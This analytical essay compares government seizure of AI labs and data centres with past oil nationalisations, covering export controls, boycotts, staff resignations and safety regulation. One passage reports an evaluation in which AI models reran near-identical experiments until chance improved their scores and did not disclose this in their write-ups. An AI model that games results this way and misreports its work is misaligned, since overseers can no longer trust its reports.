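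A government that seized a foreign lab's data centre might not get the model weights. A data centre must load the weights into its chips to serve a model, so it holds a copy. But the lab can erase that copy remotely or withdraw the keys that decrypt it, and the arrival of soldiers would give the lab time to do so. War on the Rocks recommends binding weights to secure enclaves, which are sealed parts of a chip whose contents the machine's owner can't read. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND, a research institute, told Transformer that weights would be significantly harder to secure in data centres abroad. A state that wanted the weights would probably do better to steal them secretly than to seize the data centre.

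The chips would still work, and the state could load an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) the same day. Its first problems would be maintenance and staff. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips in 2024, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about eight times a day. Local technicians could keep a data centre running for a while by taking parts from broken servers, much as Iranians kept the oilfields working after 1951 despite a shortage of spares.

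Amazon's experience in the Gulf gives some idea of how long repairs can take. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two of its data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Reuters found that its cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. War damage is much worse than ordinary wear, and the war made repairs harder. But Amazon owned the sites and could order any part it wanted, while the government in the example could not order the parts it needed.

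After two years, the seized centre's main loss would be in value. Epoch AI expects the remaining 800 megawatts in Abu Dhabi to come into use by early 2028, adding the equivalent of about 1.77 million H100s for $30.3 billion. That is roughly $17,000 per H100 of computing power, compared with $30,000 in the first phase. At the lower price, the seized centre's remaining capacity would cost about $3.7 billion to buy new, less than half of what the company had paid.

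It would also have fallen behind the best labs. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. If that continued, the cost would rise twelvefold in two years, although they think growth in frontier computing may be slowing. Better methods also halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so two years after the seizure, matching the frontier as it stood on the day of the seizure would take only an eighth as much computing power. A state with skilled researchers could make good use of that saving, but it would still trail the best labs.

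Oil that Iran could not sell in 1952 was still in the ground when the foreign companies came back for it in 1954, but unused chip time is lost for good. A government that seizes a data centre therefore can't wait out a dispute as an oil state can. But it doesn't need tankers or foreign buyers, because its own ministries and companies can use the computing power. It also keeps the building, the cooling and the grid connection, which can take years to put in place and will outlast several generations of chips.

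### How quickly can a home government cut off models?

The company's obvious response to a seizure would be to stop serving the country and end its updates. The company's home government could also forbid anyone else to supply the country. American officials showed in June 2026 how fast that can happen, although they acted against an American lab and nobody had seized anything.

According to an account published in August by Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter on 12 June. Such a letter tells a particular company that certain exports need a licence. This one covered the Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. On 26 June the department exempted some trusted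 partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos. International access to Fable returned on 1 July with tighter safeguards.

Documents from the time support most of this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and that the company was removing both models for all users. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

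The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, but only verbally. According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Reuters obtained the letter and reported that it cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Both accounts can be true, since the letter could name a danger without giving evidence for it.

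Woodward and Rogoyski also leave out how the episode ended. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that on 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that neither model needed a licence any longer. The control had lasted only 18 days, but it set a fairly broad precedent. Just Security notes that no earlier "is-informed" letter had covered so much.

The paper concludes that a government can withdraw access to frontier models within days, without notice and without regard to alliances. That seems right, and it makes cutting off models far quicker than an oil boycott, in which Abadan's storage tanks took weeks to fill. The paper's other main conclusion is that countries without a frontier lab can't realistically build one and should instead secure the means to run other people's models. It estimates that this would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

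The June order was also poorly targeted, since it cut off Americans along with everyone else. A government responding to a seizure could target a cutoff more easily, because the host's ministries and state companies are easy to identify, though individuals could still open accounts under false details. The lab would lose its customers in that country. Woodward and Rogoyski think the growing income from foreign users gives labs a commercial reason not to withdraw, but the June order overrode it.

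### Chips and money

Chips would give Washington a stronger hold than models would. American companies can't export the most advanced ones to the Gulf without government approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed exports of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). In July 2026 it loosened the rules for the UAE (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). It could tighten them again without waiting for Congress.

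Congress may add to these controls. Hancock reports that Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia in November 2026 gave lawmakers a new argument for several bills on chip exports. One of these bills, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to check where exported chips are. That might reveal that a government had moved seized chips, but it would not stop the chips from working.

The UAE also has property within American reach. Under its agreement with Washington, it promised to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. Those investments could become a target, like Citgo, the American refining company that Venezuela's creditors pursued. The UAE hosts American troops at a base near the planned campus, and Iran has attacked that base. The UAE would have to be very dissatisfied with its American partners to risk all this for chips it probably already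 owns.

The Gulf states have leverage too, however. A Just Security article on the Gulf deals says that if they fell out with Washington, they could freeze payments, turn back to Chinese suppliers or try to take control of the chips. American labs have come to rely on Gulf money as well as Gulf electricity, so the host could do some damage without seizing anything.

### Would a boycott hold?

The oil companies' boycott of Iran held because there were few sellers, they controlled the transport, and other fields could replace the lost oil. A state that seized a data centre would need suppliers rather than buyers, so the same conditions would apply to what it must import. *If Compute is the New Oil*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that compute, unlike oil, can't be captured in a single place but has several chokepoints, including chips, software and energy.

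The first two conditions seem to hold at least as well for chips as they did for oil. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Nvidia dominates the sale of the best chips and is bound by a licence rule, so restricting supply doesn't depend on the private co-operation that the oil companies needed. China might sell a host country its own chips, but American controls have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese firms since 2022, and those firms are short of chips. Smugglers could supply some, but hardly enough to rebuild a large data centre every few years.

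The boycott would probably fail for models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government evaluation that tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest American models did so in six or seven. The evaluators had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would see a smaller gap.

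That is clearly a weaker model, but a ministry translating documents or checking its software for faults could manage with it. Kimi K3 also needs a lot of hardware, which a seized data centre would provide. No supplier can recall weights once someone has downloaded them, so the home government can't control their transport as Anglo-Iranian controlled its tankers. It could still discourage their use. The Trump administration was reported in July to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and 179 founders and member companies of a technology association wrote to oppose them. China might also stop publishing its best models, leaving the host with older ones.

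A seized data centre might even find a foreign customer. Chinese companies that can't buy the best Nvidia chips would have good reason to rent them, just as Germany bought Mexican oil when others refused to. The UAE's promise to Washington rules this out for now, but a government that had seized an American company's chips would presumably no longer keep such promises. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that G42 has already drawn scrutiny for alleged links to China's military and intelligence services.

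The last condition, spare capacity, depends on how much the lab has built in the host country. Chips and data centres are scarce, so a lab that lost a large share of its compute would be as exposed as Occidental was in Libya in 1970. A lab that lost only 200 megawatts could limit customers' usage or rent compute elsewhere.

Repeated boycotts would also encourage other countries to find alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models with GPS. The United States never cut its allies off from GPS, but the possibility led Europe to build Galileo, while Russia revived its own system and China built a new one. After the June order, the French president warned that Europeans could not rely on models that might be switched off overnight.

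### Nexperia

The Netherlands tested some of these ideas in 2025 on a chipmaker rather than an AI lab. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips used by the hundred in cars. On 30 September the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law to stop Nexperia from moving assets, technology or staff without permission, because he feared that bad management would drain its know-how and production from Europe. American pressure also mattered, because the United States had restricted exports to Wingtech and had just extended such restrictions to the subsidiaries of companies on its restricted list.

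In the first week of October the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes, suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive and put Wingtech's shares under an outsider's control. The Dutch state did not take ownership. In Kobrin's terms this was an intervention, although a court carried out much of it.

China responded on 4 October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Europe but finished about 70 per cent of its chips in China, so each government controlled one stage of production. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda cut production in North America. China began allowing exports for civilian use in November, after talks between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November.

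The court's measures remained, however, and Nexperia split in practice, with its Dutch side no longer sending wafers to the Chinese plants. *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 94 per cent in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall came from the sale of Wingtech's electronics-assembly business, but the company did go from a profit of 474 million yuan to a loss of 406 million.

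Both sides then turned to their own courts. On 1 September 2026 Wingtech disclosed that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a related company, along with Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). In November the Amsterdam court barred Wingtech from interfering in Nexperia's daily business and ordered it to withdraw some of its Chinese claims, as Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026) reports. Wingtech, which faces penalties of up to €300 million, said the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). It has also threatened a claim under an investment treaty, as many expropriated oil companies have done.

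The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Wingtech says the officials also proposed separating the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company.

China's export ban got the minister's order suspended within two months, but Wingtech did not get its company back. The ban was powerful because it stopped car factories in countries outside the dispute, and their governments wanted the dispute settled. An American ban on chip exports to a country that had seized a data centre would hurt few outsiders, so Washington would face less pressure to lift it and could keep it in place for years.

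## What would a government have after taking over a lab?

A government that took over a lab in its own country would control the headquarters, the original weights, the training code and the contracts with staff and suppliers, which is much more than a foreign host could get. Governments that seized oil industries also got a working business, but the wells and refineries held up better than the ability to find new oil. A lab depends even more on its ability to develop new products, because it has to keep replacing the ones it has.

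### What changes hands

The weights would be the easiest part to take, because they are files. The government would also get any unreleased models, which might be months ahead of those on sale. It could use the lab's own chips straight away and keep the rented ones by paying the bills. jhallard, the former lab engineer, thinks officials could move computing capacity from one lab to another within weeks, provided the receiving lab could run it.

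Code and research methods are harder to pass on. An improvement in training often suits only one model design, so another lab can't simply copy it. jhallard also describes engineers who choose the settings for a training run largely on instinct, then struggle to explain why it went well or badly, so the lab's files would record the settings but not the judgement behind them.

The government would keep the lab's stored data, but labs also learn from what customers ask, prefer and complain about, and they learn less when customers leave. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026, so a new owner would also have a lot of income to lose.

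The staff could resign. High pay can attract replacements for some of them, but slowly. In 2025 Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet jhallard did not count it among the top labs in early 2026. Meta may have come closer since, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, lists a new Meta model among the strong ones that the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook in October. A government with civil-service pay scales would find it much harder than Meta did to rebuild a lab's staff.

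### How fast a seized model loses value

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, worked out how long ago a closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. His dates let us follow one model, Anthropic's Fable 5, which led the publicly available models on that index when it came out in June.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since launch |
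|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 takes the lead | 0 |
| 1 September | Anthropic's Fable 5.1 passes it | 84 |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 | 148 |
| 1 December | Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo, which roughly matches Fable 5 | 175 |

A government that seized only Fable 5, on its first day, would have held the best public model for less than three months. Within five months, anyone with enough hardware could have run a better model without paying for it. Venezuela's oil output, by contrast, took about fifteen years to fall by just over half.

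On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed models by Raschka's measure, and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Nobody can train on the private questions, so public tests may make open models look better than they are.

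A lead matters a lot in hacking, because a flaw is much less useful to an attacker once others can find it too. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that Kimi matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. In July the institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on such tasks, and it thinks the gap has broadly held.

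The leading American labs are even closer to one another. Vals AI's *RSI Index* includes a task in which a model has 24 hours and one chip to write a program that compresses data as tightly as possible. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 0.50, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 0.45 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 0.43. This is only one task, but it suggests that customers of a seized lab could find a close substitute. Anglo-Iranian's customers could find substitutes in 1951 because Kuwait and Iraq had oil to spare.

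A ministry could use a seized model for routine jobs for years after better ones come out, but it could probably get an equally good model without seizing a lab. The main reason to seize a lab would be to gain its ability to make the next model, which depends on the people who work there.

### jhallard's thought experiment

jhallard imagines a sequel to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in which the government wins every confrontation with a lab but ends up with much less than it wanted. He or she sets aside the legal questions and assumes that a determined government will find a way past them. The scenario is a thought experiment, not a forecast, but we can check its steps against the oil nationalisations and the events of 2026.

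At first, the government would have a model its military already uses, but on its own terms. jhallard expects the model to lose its lead within a quarter and, within a year, to risk falling behind what hobbyists can run at home. The Fable 5 dates fit the first prediction almost exactly. The second looks too strong, because Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights, far more than home computers can handle.

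The government then gets the newest model, but the model refuses some military requests. The refusals come from its training, so officials can't remove them by changing the contract or switching off a filter, and they need the people who trained it. Venezuela had a similar problem in 1976, when it paid the old oil companies for technical help, but the payments could not make up for the exploration those companies had neglected.

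Next the government compels the lab to retrain the model without the refusals. The lab obeys, but the work takes twice as long as usual because people stop working late, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves. The oil record gives little evidence that staff would slow down like this. Aramco's staff kept its fields running well as ownership passed to the Saudi state, and Çakır Melek's figures cover who left and who arrived but don't measure how hard anyone worked.

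After that, three or four important people resign within a month. jhallard expects senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, to go first, because the order affects their work most and many can afford to leave. Managers then have to reorganise several teams.

The oil cases support this step better than any other. Iran and later PDVSA kept existing equipment running without many of their experts, and the harm appeared only years later. The loss would harm a lab sooner, though, since it needs a new model every few months. But the oil countries lost most of their experts, and it is far from obvious that losing four people would do comparable damage.

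Investors then get scared. jhallard put the labs' valuations at about 25 times their revenue. At that multiple, Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February would imply revenue of about $15 billion a year. Any new risk could therefore sharply lower a lab's valuation and push it towards the "bailout trap". Oil companies cut their spending in Venezuela after 1958 in response to political risk.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 suggests otherwise. The government banned its products and threatened worse, yet by August its revenue was more than four times that $15 billion, and in early December its Fable 5.2 led Raschka's comparison. The threat alone did not start the spiral, but the scenario's harsher steps remain untested, because the courts had blocked much of the ban and nobody had forced the company to retrain a model.

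The last step is the bailout, which also commits the lab to more classified work. Staff then need security clearances, which divide the company into those who are allowed to know about a project and those who aren't. Oil nationalisations have no close parallel to the bailout, because a nationalised oilfield usually covered its own costs.

But the clearances could recreate the problem that Çakır Melek found in Venezuela. A takeover by the American government would not expel foreigners, but labs employ many people on visas, and a clearance rule could shut them out of the most important work. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the export order on Mythos covered Anthropic's foreign employees for two weeks.

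The scenario ends with the government controlling a lab that has fallen behind rivals and open-weight developers. jhallard also considers effects on the wider industry. The government could back one favoured lab and weaken the competition that drove it. Researchers and investors could move abroad. Or several labs could compete to be the government's easiest partner, so that their safety rules drift towards whatever officials want.

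The last of these looks most like the situation in 2026. Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection signed agreements for military use of their technology, according to *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's reporting.

### Who has left over government work?

Several people resigned from American AI companies in 2026 over military contracts. The first well-known case was Caitlin Kalinowski, who left OpenAI in March, soon after its deal with the Pentagon. She objected to surveillance without judicial oversight and to weapons that could kill without human approval. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that she managed hardware and operations and was not a researcher.

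Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that Google's April deal allowed its models to serve "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that hindered the government. If he is right, the Pentagon got by agreement much of what the government in jhallard's story had to compel.

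Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, sent the lab's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for contract limits. He also urged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to threaten to leave. Neither effort worked, and Turner resigned in June. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that after the deal he "just couldn't do any more work".

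Two more people from DeepMind followed in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon used its AI and to have no power to veto those uses. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, interviewed Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on electricity grids. She stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned six months later. Her absence and Turner's inability to work are real examples, though only two, of the slowdown that jhallard imagined.

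The BBC also spoke to others who were leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) covers the resignation of René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security rather than AI research. Dean also left Google, but according to an August update to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. He would be the most damaging loss on the list because he helped lead work on Google's Gemini models.

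Far fewer people left than protested. About a thousand Google employees had signed an open letter against the deal by early May, and DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise over military contracts (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Biddle also describes a wave of researchers who quit for a different reason, their fear of AI itself. The loss of these people has not visibly set Google back so far, and its Gemini 4 was still close to the leaders on the Vals AI task. The effects of the departures could take longer to appear, and most of those who left had no known role in training Google's main models.

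Protest achieved more in 2018. Google did not renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon scheme to analyse drone footage, after thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Nolan's interviewees say staff had less influence in 2026 because layoffs had made people more cautious, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff used to organise, and its main rivals had accepted similar terms.

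The last reason also distinguishes AI from oil. When the British staff left Abadan, their employer wanted them to go and had operations elsewhere. A researcher who objects to military work has few large labs to move to apart from Anthropic. Turner wrote that he had not joined another AI company.

All of these people left companies that had agreed to the government's terms, and none left Anthropic, which had refused. Staff who resign because their managers gave in might stay and resist if the government took the lab by force, at least while they thought they could win. The oil evidence is of little use here, because the foreign technicians were loyal mostly to the company that employed them.

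### Fewer people to lose

jhallard sets out the best objection to the whole scenario. Labs are trying to automate their own research, and each success makes them less dependent on people who can walk away. A lab that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure. One run by 15 executives who oversee automated research is more like a weapons contractor, and governments know how to deal with those. They can replace executives, investigate them or put their own people on the board. A patient government might therefore do best to wait.

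The labs have gone some way towards automating their own work. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol largely carried out by itself the post-training of a smaller model, Luna (post-training is the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* also reports that, by Anthropic's own figure, humans make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about the direction of its incremental work between big changes of approach.

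In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI's Owen and Bye (2026) tested a harder ability, inventing a new method. They gave two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each and no internet access. Each model had to find a post-training technique about as good as a recent one that human researchers had developed and neither model had seen.

Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its approach made training much slower. After adjusting for that and excluding improvements that came only from repeated attempts, the researchers put the figure at 15 per cent. Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither made this clear in its write-up. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some of the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions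 of the model).

Newer models did not match the human paper, even though it was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best by rebuilding part of the published method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and abandoned it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research but is improving exceptionally fast. On the Vals AI task, for example, Fable 5.1 scored 0.44 and its successor 0.50, and the successor's program came within 1 per cent of an established compression program.

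The Luna result and Epoch AI's test are compatible, because training a smaller model by known methods is easier than inventing better methods. A government that seized a lab today could probably use the lab's own AI to keep making modest improvements with fewer staff, much as Iranians kept Abadan working. It would still need experts to look for new methods and to notice when the AI exaggerated its results, because officials without that skill could easily believe the exaggerations.

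If the automation of AI research succeeds, labs will become more like oilfields, because their success will depend mostly on chips and electricity, which a state can seize or buy, and much less on human researchers, who can resign. Vernon's obsolescing bargain would then fit AI labs better than it does now. But rivals would also have automated researchers, so a seized lab could still fall behind if it had less compute or its new managers chose badly. The few experts who remained might also have more bargaining power than any researcher has today, a possibility that jhallard leaves open.

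### What would a lab do if it expected a takeover?

Oil companies that expected to lose their Venezuelan fields pumped faster, explored less and sent their foreign staff home. A lab in the same position might release models sooner, cut long-term research, and move people and computing abroad. It would have less reason to cut spending on models, though, because they earn their money quickly.

As an example with invented figures, suppose a lab expects the state to take it over in two years and pay nothing for future profits. If a new model costs $2 billion to train and brings in $4 billion over eight months, the lab should still train it, because it will collect the money well before the takeover. A data centre that costs $10 billion and brings in $3 billion a year will have earned only $6 billion by then, so the lab would rather rent capacity than build it. The lab would also lose interest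 in research that might pay off in five years.

American owners have less reason to behave this way than oil companies did, since the Constitution entitles them to the market value of what the government takes. They may doubt they would receive a fair price, but they would not expect to lose everything.

There is no clear sign that any lab has yet acted out of fear of seizure. Anthropic launched new versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026, but competition is enough to explain that pace. In April, weeks after the Pentagon's threats, it held back Mythos. A company rushing to sell before a takeover would have been unlikely to do that.

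OpenAI was also cautious, launching GPT-5.6 Sol only to "trusted partners" on 26 June, while the export order was still keeping Fable 5 from the public (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). Government pressure may have slowed releases that summer.

Investment has not obviously fallen either. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June to sell shares to the public. Nervous owners may sell shares to turn part of a company into cash, but companies also sell them to raise money to grow. American labs are using more computing abroad, but OpenAI announced its Abu Dhabi project in 2025, before the dispute with the Pentagon, and was attracted by electricity and Gulf money. Moving abroad would offer limited protection anyway, since the June order applied to foreign users anywhere in the world.

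The lack of evidence isn't surprising, because the American government has not announced any plan to take over a lab. Oil companies in Venezuela were responding to a definite decision, and their cutbacks are easy to trace in drilling and employment records. Labs publish much less about their research, so similar cutbacks could go unnoticed for some time. If OpenAI and Anthropic complete their share sales, they will have to report their research spending, which would make a cut easier to see.

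## Would a lab's safety practices survive a takeover?

A lab's safety practices depend partly on staff who might leave after a takeover, and partly on company rules, contracts and a few laws, some of which a new owner could change on its first day. Governments that took over oilfields faced a similar question, because they also became responsible for preventing blowouts and fires.

### Accidents at state and private oil companies

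Both kinds of owner have had disasters. Four of the best known are these:

| Accident | Operator | Owner | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ixtoc I well, Mexico, 1979 | Pemex | State | About 3 million barrels spilled |
| Piper Alpha platform, North Sea, 1988 | Occidental | Private | 167 deaths |
| Deepwater Horizon rig, Gulf of Mexico, 2010 | BP | Private | 11 deaths, about 3.2 million barrels spilled |
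| Amuay refinery, Venezuela, 2012 | PDVSA | State | More than 40 deaths |

The two blowouts were similar, although they happened 31 years apart under different kinds of owner. At Ixtoc I, the crew lost control of the pressure in an exploratory well, and the blowout preventer, a stack of valves that should seal the well in an emergency, could not cut through the thick pipe inside it. At BP's well, the cement failed, the crew misread a pressure test, and the blowout preventer also failed. Both Pemex and BP were using private contractors' rigs.

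On Piper Alpha, workers restarted a pump without knowing that an earlier shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Managers on neighbouring platforms kept sending oil into the shared pipelines while Piper Alpha burned, partly because they were reluctant to shut down without permission from shore. At the Amuay refinery, leaking gas drifted until something ignited it. PDVSA, which ran the refinery, had dismissed much of its experienced staff in 2003, but nobody has shown that this caused the fire.

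Four accidents can't show which kind of owner is safer, and there doesn't seem to be a good statistical comparison. *Does Ownership Matter?* (Wolf, 2008) compares state and private oil companies using 1,001 yearly observations from 1987 to 2006, but it covers performance and efficiency, not accidents. The industry's safety statistics cover only companies that take part, so a careless state company could stay out. ISHN's *Oil, gas industry fatalities down globally* (2013), for example, reports figures from 49 members of the oil producers' association.

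Major accidents are also too rare for a short record to show much about how safe a company is. Suppose a safe company has one every 40 years on average and a dangerous company has one every 20. The safe company has a 78 per cent chance of avoiding a major accident for a decade, but the dangerous one still has a 61 per cent chance. Frontier labs have existed for only a few years, so their clean records are similarly weak evidence.

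State companies can adopt good safety practices from private ones. Zadorian (2023) studied state oil companies in Russia and Brazil that had sold some of their shares on the stock market. These companies adopted ExxonMobil's and other private companies' methods of managing health, safety and the environment, partly to convince investors that they were run as businesses and not as state bureaucracies. Zadorian examined what the companies said and did about safety, not whether they had fewer accidents. Still, the study suggests that outside shareholders can give a state company a reason to care about safety that a wholly state-owned lab would lack.

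### When the inspector and the operator have the same boss

A government that owns an oil company usually inspects it too. If inspectors fine the company, money moves from one part of the state to another. Closing a refinery reduces the treasury's income, and a critical report embarrasses the minister who may have to approve it.

In 2012, Rafael Ramírez was both Venezuela's oil minister and president of PDVSA, the state oil company, so he ran the company he was supposed to oversee. After the explosion at PDVSA's Amuay refinery that year, the official investigation concluded that saboteurs had loosened the bolts on a pump, while independent Venezuelan engineers blamed poor maintenance. Nobody had both the power to investigate PDVSA properly and enough independence to settle the matter.

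Victims may also find it harder to make a state pay. Oil from Ixtoc I reached the beaches of Texas, but Mexico refused to compensate Americans for the damage. Deepwater Horizon cost BP more than $60 billion. Liability on that scale gives private companies a strong reason to prevent spills, although the risk of liability did not prevent Deepwater Horizon.

Private ownership, however, doesn't remove the inspector's conflict of interest. When the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, Britain's Department of Energy was responsible for both North Sea production and platform safety. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended moving safety to a separate agency, the Health and Safety Executive, and the government did so. In 2010 the American agency that inspected offshore rigs also collected the government's oil revenue, and the Obama administration broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon spill. State ownership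 makes this conflict worse because the government has even more money at stake and is blamed for accidents.

### Norway's three bodies

Norway tried to avoid the problem from the start. In 1972 its parliament created both Statoil, a state oil company, and the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, which regulated every company on the Norwegian shelf, including Statoil. A ministry remained in charge of policy.

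In *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots*, Heller and Marcel contrast this with two other arrangements, in which the regulator is either the oil ministry or the state company itself.

The separation did not keep Statoil out of trouble, but it gave others a way to respond. In the late 1980s the company overspent so badly on its Mongstad refinery that the chief executive and the board lost their jobs. PESD, a Stanford University energy research programme, describes the record as "messy and political" but says the system could curb Statoil's excesses at a few important moments. In *Norway's Evolving Champion*, a study of the company, Thurber and Istad argue that Norway's success depended on much more than having separate bodies.

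Norway's petroleum directorate was responsible for both getting the most out of the oilfields and keeping them safe, so in 2004 the government moved the safety inspectors into their own agency. That November, gas escaped from a well beneath Statoil's Snorre A platform. The new agency published a report that severely criticised the company's planning, and Statoil accepted a fine of 80 million kroner. A regulator that belonged to Statoil would have been much less likely to publish such a report.

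*Exporting the 'Norwegian Model'*, a study of ten oil-producing countries, found that separating the industry's commercial, policy and regulatory roles worked where the state had capable institutions and politicians faced real competition. Leaders without serious rivals could often run the industry adequately through a single body, though a change of leader might upset the arrangement.

Countries with few skilled regulators sometimes did better by keeping the functions together until they had trained more people. Separating them was hardest in countries with lively political competition but weak institutions. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance*, a companion study of eight countries, gives the example of Nigeria, where no single group could control the whole industry and separation was often impossible.

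These studies are about how well countries developed their oil industries, and a country can do that well and still have serious accidents. They therefore don't show that the Norwegian model makes oil production safer elsewhere. But the conditions they identify probably matter for safety too, since a weak regulator can't inspect a rig properly whichever ministry it belongs to.

### What holds a lab's safety practices in place

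AI labs have fewer outside inspectors than oil companies do. Five of their main safety practices rest on quite different foundations:

| Practice | What holds it in place | Would it bind a state owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to refuse some requests | Company policy | No, but the refusals last until someone retrains the model |
| Testing before release | Company policy, with some legal duties to publish results | Weakly, especially if only the government uses the model |
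| Published safety framework | State laws | Probably not, if the federal government runs the lab |
| Outside evaluators | Contracts and company policy | Only while the contracts last |
| Power to delay a release | Company policy | No, the new owner takes over the power |

The main state law already in force is the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

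The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

These laws leave most of the content of a framework to the lab. Under SB 53, a lab that wants to weaken its framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. An analysis for the California Assembly called the bill "a very light-touch approach", much narrower than an earlier bill that the governor had vetoed. A private owner could therefore legally change much of a lab's framework, as long as it did so openly.

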